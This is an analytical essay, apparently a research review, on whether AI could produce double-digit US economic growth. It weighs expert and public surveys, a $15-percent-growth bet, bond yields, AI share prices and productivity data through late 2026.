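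Moll and Imas's last condition is that automated research makes technology improve explosively, but double-digit growth doesn't strictly require this. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in the final year with almost no contribution from research, because firms rapidly adopt AI for 30 percent of tasks and add a great deal of capital. But this growth ends when AI has no new tasks to take over. Keeping growth above 10 percent for decades would probably require faster research as well.

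Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed almost everything, to an economy made up mostly of other kinds of work. They also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant mathematics. These reasons may explain why someone believes a forecast, but they are not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

History gives some support to both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Those countries show that an economy can build factories, train people and move workers between industries fast enough for double-digit growth. However, they could copy technology and buy equipment that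 already existed elsewhere, whereas the United States would need AI to supply new technology at the same pace.

Even someone who finds each of the five conditions fairly likely may doubt that all of them will hold. If each had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 8 percent. But they are not independent, because AI that could run most of the economy would probably also be good at research and at defending computer systems, and firms would have strong reasons to invest in it. If automation across the whole economy had a 20 percent chance of happening by 2040, and the conditions needed for double-digit growth then had a 50 percent chance of following, the chance of such growth would be 10 percent.

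## What economists, AI companies and investors expect

Few of the economists and AI specialists who have given detailed forecasts expect double-digit growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and coauthors from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average to complete, and about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts invited finished it.

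Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI. The last column gives the economists' median forecast of annual US growth in each scenario.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
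|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The next table gives each group's median growth forecast, first with all possibilities taken into account and then for rapid progress only.

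| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists were very unsure about rapid progress. They typically saw a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent.

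GDP growth understates the productivity gain they expect, because they also think fewer people will work. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Labor productivity in that scenario grows 4.0 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the slow scenario. That 2-point difference is larger than the 1.3 points in the electricity comparison.

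In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an aging population, trade conflicts, and shortages of power and chips. Even with rapid progress, they expected people to use generative AI for only 24 percent of work hours in 2030. Karger and colleagues found that respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

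### Advances since the survey closed

AI has improved a great deal since February 2026. Agents complete far more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than they did when the survey began. According to Faisal, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and other famous problems in mathematics.

In programming, this is close to the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario, and it comes four years before the scenario's date. But METR's main measure requires success only half the time, while the scenario requires AI to do nearly all such jobs as reliably as a person. The mathematical results resemble the research in the rapid scenario, though mathematics needs no laboratory.

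Economists who updated their probabilities might still change their growth forecasts very little. Weighting their three growth forecasts by their original probabilities gives 2.5 percent. If they now put the chances at 10 percent for slow progress, 40 percent for moderate and 50 percent for rapid, the result would be

0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 = 2.9 percent.

Forecasts from a separate expert panel in February 2026 fit this pattern. According to Karger and colleagues, the panel's members thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

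### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The published forecasts he collected give this view some support. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, whereas in Korinek and Suh's main scenario AI does all tasks within twenty years.

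Karger and his coauthors reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. Each respondent had given a middle forecast for growth, a low one and a high one, both overall and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and worked out what that person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then split the variance of all the economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. These are the results for growth in the late 2020s:

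| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress below 17 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. But the median growth forecast is only 0.6 points higher for moderate progress than for slow, so moving 43 percentage points of probability (the gap between 17 and 60) from slow to moderate raises expected growth by only about 0.26 points (0.43 × 0.6). Growth forecasts for the rapid scenario alone differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

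Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI, but probably not much. If half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the median forecasts would produce a variance of 0.09 (0.3²), or 4 percent of the total of 2.23. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI for the same scenario, but the respondents' written explanations suggest that most pictured the scenarios in similar ways.

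Both sides can be right because they studied different forecasts. Cunningham compared published models with very different assumptions about AI. Survey respondents all considered the same scenarios, and even the rapid one may fall short of what the most optimistic people at AI companies expect. Yet in that scenario, AI experts forecast 5.3 percent growth for the late 2040s and economists 3.5 percent, so the two groups would still disagree about growth even if they agreed about AI.

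Shenk more usefully separates three disputes: whether AI can learn tasks with no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Better test scores could help settle the first, but the second requires evidence from hospitals, schools and other places where rules limit what AI may do.

### What American adults expect

Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 for the Anthropic scenarios. Korinek and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to match a professional on six of them by 2030. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, and to finish that work in about a third less time. About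 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on suitable tasks, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

The researchers put these answers into their model, which gave median growth of 5.3 percent in the year before the start of 2030. That is more than twice the 2.4 percent a year that the public predicted in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, partly because growth in the model speeds up toward the end. Averaged over the six years from 2024, the model's growth is about 3.4 percent a year, still one percentage point above the public's forecast.

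Better AI models came out between the two surveys, but the difference in method probably matters too. Respondents to the Anthropic survey did not forecast growth themselves. The 5.3 percent depends on the answers of the 3,259 people who completed all five questions and on the economic model's assumptions, including how easily firms can add capital. The survey is therefore better evidence of what Americans think AI will be able to do than of how much growth they expect.

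### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll's bet against explosive growth is one of three that five people agreed to on the social network X in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win the bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. That peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The bet uses figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and relies on the bureau's third estimate if the increase is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent. The stakes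 rise with consumer prices. Nobody holds the money in the meantime, and if MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity.

Steady growth of 10 percent a year would not meet this condition, and the extreme Anthropic scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent in its final year, would meet it only narrowly.

At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. But people who bet on that growth would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where they might need the money less. If a dollar were worth half as much to them then as it is today, each winning dollar staked would bring a gain worth $2 instead of $4, and they would need at least a one-in-three chance of winning to accept the bet.

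### What interest rates can reveal

The same reasoning applies to lending. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), both expectations therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The usual formula is

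real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction − allowance for uncertainty.

Growth here means growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose γ is 2 and investors come to expect growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent for five years at some point in the next thirty. Expected average growth over the thirty years rises by about 1.33 percentage points, so the thirty-year interest rate should rise by about 2.7 percentage points.

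In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

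However, low rates may be compatible with fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The formula treats everyone as one average person, but AI could enrich shareholders while leaving workers worse off. Workers who feared for their wages would want safe savings, and their demand could push rates down.

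*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bonds responded on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns that bond buyers earn, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

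With γ at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi mention other explanations, including wealthy households saving their gains from AI and a stronger economy making government debt safer, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

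*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that bond yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit the explanations based on inequality if investors think open models spread the gains more widely. Bond yields therefore suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they are a poor guide to how much growth investors expect.

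### The fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction.

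A fall of that size can happen without investors expecting less from AI. If a company's profits grow 7 percent a year and investors discount them at 10 percent, its shares are worth 33 times this year's profit (1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)). If investors become more nervous and discount at 11 percent, the shares are worth 25 times profit, a quarter less, even though expected profits haven't changed.

Even if investors expected lower profits from AI, it would be unclear what that meant for productivity. If customers are getting less from AI than investors had hoped, productivity forecasts should come down too. But if competition is forcing AI companies to cut prices, the value lost by shareholders may be going to customers instead.

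### Incentives and blind spots

People at AI companies often own shares that are worth more when others expect rapid growth. They also see new models first, so they may notice an acceleration before anyone else. Executives who predict double-digit growth don't represent the views of the whole field, since the AI experts in the survey gave the same median forecast for the late 2020s as the economists.

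Economists usually have less money at stake, but they may rely too heavily on history. The survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled forecasts toward those rates. An economist who wrongly predicts 10 percent growth will also stand out more than one who wrongly predicts 2.5 percent along with many others. The accurate forecasters built their records mainly in tournaments on world politics, which are a limited test of the ability to predict growth in the 2040s.

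Members of the public have little to gain from any particular answer, but many have no firm view. Investors have a strong reason to think carefully because they lose money when they are wrong. But they could not collect on a correct bet that AI will cause human extinction, and a fund manager whose clients check results every quarter has little reason to prepare for growth in 2040. Investors also promote what they sell. PIMCO, a large bond manager, argues that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term. That view suits its business, but it is also consistent with the fall in yields around model releases.

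## What the productivity data show so far

National statistics can test a productivity forecast only if AI's effect is large enough to stand out from the usual ups and downs. In the model from Korinek and colleagues, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it 10 percent of the times they did those tasks. With a log gain of 0.30, the effect on TFP is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025,

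or about 0.25 percent. This is the total since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over three and a half years it averages 0.07 percentage points a year. If capital kept pace with output, labor productivity would be about 0.4 percent higher.

Workers' reports imply a larger effect. In August 2026, American workers said that AI saved them 2.1 hours for every 100 they worked. If they had used all of that time to produce more, labor productivity would be 2.1 percent higher and total factor productivity about 1.3 percent higher. These estimates are probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them and may spend some of that time on other things. The effect on labor productivity so far is therefore plausibly between 0.4 and 2.1 percent.

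### Revisions can be as large as the effect

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but by late March the reported figure was 1.8 percent (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026). The reported figure for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4 percent in early September (Newsroom America) to 2.1 percent in November (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). Longer averages also change. In March 2026 the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked, which helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

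The last column of the table shows how much each revision changed the estimated level of productivity. Each figure is the revision to the quarter's annual rate divided by four.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | −0.25% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | +0.2% |
| Yearly average since 2019 | 2.0% | 2.2% | about +1% |

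The revision to a single quarter was as large as the whole TFP gain that the Anthropic model implies. TFP growth also varies widely from year to year. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP grew 3.9 percent in 2021, fell 1.1 percent in 2022, and grew 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025.

Today's data therefore can't distinguish an AI effect of zero from one of a few tenths of a point a year, but they make a very large effect implausible. Labor productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so if AI had contributed 3 points, output per hour would have fallen 0.9 percent without it. Counting the intangible investment that the data miss could add perhaps half a point a year to measured growth, which is too little to change this conclusion.

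The data are much less informative about 2030. In all three Anthropic scenarios, AI's effect in mid-2026 is well under half a percent of total factor productivity, so weak figures now are as consistent with the extreme scenario as with the modest one.

### The latest figures

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, above the 2.8 percent forecasters had expected, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3 percent. Growth over four quarters is a better guide than growth in any single quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts it at 2.1 percent. That is slightly below the 2.5 percent recorded over the four quarters of 2025, so productivity growth did not speed up in a year when AI models improved rapidly.

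The next table puts recent growth in context with annual averages for private businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Capital per hour | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

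Labor productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019. Total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 points of the increase, and most of the rest comes from capital.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data through the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the United States is in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, but only a 21 percent chance based on total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. A chart in Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* extends the TFP series to June 2026 and still shows no lasting acceleration.

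A probability of 21 percent is weak evidence against a boom, because the model's results would have been inconclusive early in the last one too. When the San Francisco Fed's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but did not yet show that a boom had begun. The estimate based on labor productivity was more optimistic than the one based on TFP, as it is now. Economists at the time knew even less, since they had only the unrevised figures.

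Britain's productivity figures depend heavily on how hours are counted. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, as output rose 2.0 percent and hours fell 0.5 percent. These are the first quarterly figures to use a new method. The old household survey recorded more hours than payroll data did, which made productivity growth look weaker.

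### Competing explanations for the pickup

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. Syverson (2026) gives more detail on the timing. Labor productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, leaving aside a temporary jump and fall during the pandemic. The faster growth began before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still small. It coincided with a rise in job switching and new businesses, both of which can move workers to more productive firms.

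Weak hiring is another possible cause. The US economy grew about 2.5 percent a year over the three years to early 2026, while employment growth slowed to almost nothing. In the short run, a firm that puts off replacing people can get more output per hour from those who remain, but that gain fades if they can't keep up the pace. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that a lack of hiring may now be holding productivity back.

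The best-known case that AI is already raising productivity came from Erik Brynjolfsson in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of job growth in 2025, while output still appeared to be growing strongly. He estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. He was right that fewer hours for the same output would mean higher productivity, but the official figure for 2025 was 2.1 percent. Strong output with little hiring also has several possible explanations unrelated to AI.

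A better argument for AI is that it could be sustaining the pickup even if something else started it. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that its role becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year since mid-2022 adds up to nearly 3 percent. An AI effect of 0.4 to 2.1 percent would explain between about a seventh and about three quarters of that. The lower part of this range is more likely, given the timing and the firm-level evidence below.

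Brynjolfsson also has a $400 bet, reported in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), with Robert Gordon, the economist who doubts that computing can match electricity's effect on productivity. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth averaged 2.2 percent over the first six years, so he needs only about 1.2 percent a year over the remaining four. He could easily win even if AI contributes nothing, because much of his lead dates from before companies used language models.

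### Building data centers and using AI

Data-center construction can raise GDP growth even if nobody becomes more productive. According to an account of their paper by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Carollo and colleagues project that data-center investment will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of GDP. They also estimate that about half of the spending goes on imports, mostly high-tech equipment. Imports don't count toward GDP because they are produced abroad.

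Suppose data-center investment rises by $300 billion in a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP. If half of that buys imported equipment, the increase adds about 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth that year. If investment then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, likewise find that the investment boom of 2025 raised GDP by much less than it raised spending. Some of the remaining gain comes at the expense of other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes data centers putting upward pressure on interest rates, which lower housing investment offsets.

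Data center construction has an even smaller effect on productivity, because it adds to hours worked as well as output. An electrician who wires a data center instead of an office block produces about the same value per hour. Once the data center is running, its servers can raise labor productivity by increasing the capital available per worker (capital deepening), but that alone does not raise total factor productivity (TFP).

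The San Francisco Fed's economists suggest that AI investment may explain why labor productivity has recently grown so much faster than total factor productivity. But the official figures so far show little sign that data centers have raised productivity growth, even by adding capital. Capital grew 2.7 percent in 2025, about as fast as in the previous four years, and the contribution of capital per hour to labor productivity growth fell from 1.1 percentage points in 2024 to 0.9. These figures are preliminary and divide capital into only six types, compared with 90 in the final version, so they may understate the growth of servers.

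### Industries that use more AI

If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it heavily should have improved more than others. Syverson compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. The change tended to be larger in industries where more firms used AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity growth sped up a great deal even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against relying on this, since removing the industry that fits a pattern worst makes almost any pattern look stronger. The later period also includes three years before ChatGPT. Industries such as finance and software could have gained from remote work or earlier digital tools,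 then adopted AI sooner because they were already digital.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI. But a small group of industries produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The sector is small, however. By Syverson's method, if an industry with 2 percent of all work hours raises its productivity growth by 5 percentage points, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to national productivity growth.

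The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so government statisticians Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated its effect indirectly from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises productivity and is associated with a shift toward younger, less educated workers. The shift toward younger workers is hard to reconcile with a study cited by Carollo and colleagues, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers. One of these findings may be wrong, or young workers may be losing jobs in exposed occupations while gaining them elsewhere in the same industries.

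### What firms and workers report

In the survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, more than 80 percent reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is compatible with a small national gain. If 80 percent of firms gained nothing and the other 20 percent gained 2 percent, the average gain would be 0.4 percent, the same as the lower estimate for labor productivity above.

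The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up 1.4 percent, output up 0.8 percent and employment down 0.7 percent. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Their forecast for labor productivity works out to about 0.5 percentage points a year, which is well above Acemoglu's but far below the middle Anthropic scenario.

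A second survey, by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, covered about 750 US executives, who believed AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up, though executives may also be overestimating the gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. These statements may also overstate the gains, since investors generally like to hear about AI.

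Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official data on pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including programmers, teachers, accountants and customer service staff. Those who used AI said it saved them about 3 percent of their time, but their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of comparable workers. The first version of the study ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent.

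Productivity may have risen even though the study found no effect on pay. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have used the time they saved to do better work or take longer breaks. The surveys also predate today's agents. But the study shows that workers can save time for a year or two without a visible change in economic records. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) describes the same gap between gains on single tasks and measurable gains for firms, and attributes it partly to uneven adoption and a lack of complementary investment.

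### What GDP misses

Much of what people do with AI at home never enters the productivity statistics. In a 2025 survey cited by Carollo and colleagues, about half of adults used AI outside work, mostly to find information and write. If a family stops paying an adviser $300 to prepare its tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $300 even though the family still gets its return done.

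The consumer surplus from generative AI is roughly 0.6 percent of GDP. If all of it had appeared since late 2022 and GDP counted it, annual growth would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher. That is more than the 0.07 points a year that the Anthropic model implies for total factor productivity, though the two partly overlap.

### Measurements to watch

The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in business total factor productivity over the next decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026). Their paper, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also studies cases in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 point. Additions of about 0.1, 0.5 and 1 point can serve as low, middle and high forecasts.

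National TFP data will take a long time to distinguish between the forecasts. Suppose that TFP growth in a typical year differs from its trend by one percentage point. The average over n years is then uncertain by about 1/√n points. An effect of x points a year is clearly detectable once it is twice that uncertainty, which takes (2/x)² years. A 1-point effect would take four years to detect and a 0.5-point effect would take 16. A 0.1-point effect would take 400 years, which is too long for these data to confirm the low forecast.

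Other measurements will be useful sooner. The table shows roughly what each should look like under the three forecasts.

| Measurement | Low | Middle | High | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log gain in long trials that count finished products | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2027–2028 |
| Share of work hours spent using AI | 6% or less | 9% | 12% | spring 2028 |
| Three-year gain in output per hour that executives attribute to AI | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | early 2029 |
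| Average TFP growth from 2027 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2031 for the high forecast, 2040s for the middle one |

The figures assume a log gain of 0.40 and a share of work hours that grows steadily from 5.3 percent in August 2026. Smaller shares would be enough if agents did much of their work unattended. In early 2026, executives expected 1.4 percent, which is between the low and middle forecasts, so surveying the same firms again in 2029 would test both the forecasts and the executives' judgment.

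Forecasts of explosive growth can be tested sooner. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, TFP is 13.4 percent higher by the start of 2030, which requires AI to add an average of more than 3 percentage points a year to TFP growth from mid-2026. An effect that large would be visible within a year or two, even in noisy data. If the TFP figures for 2028, due in early 2029, still show growth of about 1 percent, that scenario will almost certainly not happen on schedule.
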